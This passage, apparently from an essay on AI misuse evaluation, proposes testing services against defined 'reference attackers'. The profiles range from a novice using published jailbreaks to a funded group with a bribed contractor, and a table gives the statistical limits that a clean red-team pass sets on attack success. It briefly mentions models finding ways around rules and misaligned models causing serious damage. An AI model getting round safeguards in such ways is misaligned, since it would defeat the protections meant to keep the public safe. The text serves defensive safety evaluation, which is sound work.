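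Touzet and colleagues themselves doubt that the nuclear version would transfer. Reactor designers prove that a plant can survive a fixed list of accidents, but Touzet and colleagues consider such a list unworkable for advanced AI because the range of possible behaviour is too large, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes. A reference attacker avoids part of this objection because it fixes the attacker's resources and leaves the methods to the testers. However, Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and ten failed attacks can't show that. They therefore call for research into AI systems that could be proved safe.

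For rare and very serious misuse, using both a fixed attacker and a risk estimate seems best, as long as a good result on one can't excuse a bad result on the other. Otherwise the invented company could fail the test against the fixed attacker and then argue that attacks are too rare to matter, based on the least reliable number in the tree. The test should determine whether the service may run, and the estimate should guide what to improve next and show how much risk remains from stronger attackers. For frequent, smaller harms such as routine fraud, the company can count incidents every month, so an estimate from those records may be enough.

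### Using several reference attackers

Choosing one reference attacker draws attention away from the others. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work already concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects terrorist groups and states. They add that tests for one weapon can't stand in for tests of another, because making sarin takes different steps from making a virus. Companies also lack the classified intelligence to judge which attackers are realistic, while governments lack the companies' records of suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want formal partnerships to combine this information, which would also be a sensible way to define a reference attacker.

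Zvi makes a related objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage. If a company has prepared for eight named dangers, its success against them is little evidence that it is safe from a ninth. The objection applies equally to human attackers.

The obvious reply is to use several attackers. The invented company could add a weaker one and a stronger one.

| Invented attacker | Resources | Test | Highest chance of success that a clean pass allows |
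|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 hours, 3 accounts, published jailbreaks only | 60 people, 1,200 hours | 5% |
| Expert | 100 hours, 50 accounts | 10 teams, 1,000 hours | 26% |
| Funded group | 2,000 hours, 500 accounts, one bribed contractor | 2 teams, 4,000 hours | 78% |

The novice test gives the tightest limit on the success rate for about the same effort as the expert test, which is useful if most attackers are novices. The funded group's test costs the most and provides almost no information about the success rate. It is still worth running because two strong teams may find a weakness that the company can fix, but if they find none, the company shouldn't treat that as proof that the system is safe. The company should share what it learns with whichever government agency would have to deal with such a group.

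Each attacker also needs separate lists of requests for biological, chemical and other weapons. Resources alone may be a poor way to rank attackers. A patient novice with a clear plan might be more dangerous than a brilliant hobbyist. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared real cases of AI misuse with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and its results challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is.

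A set of three attackers can still leave out one that nobody imagined. Zvi suggests that a list of threats is much better evidence when the company hasn't prepared for those particular threats, just as researchers test a model on questions it hasn't seen. The invented company could ask an outside group to describe a fourth attacker each year and keep the description sealed until the test begins. If the service passes the three published tests but fails the sealed one, the company has probably been preparing for the published descriptions rather than for attackers in general.
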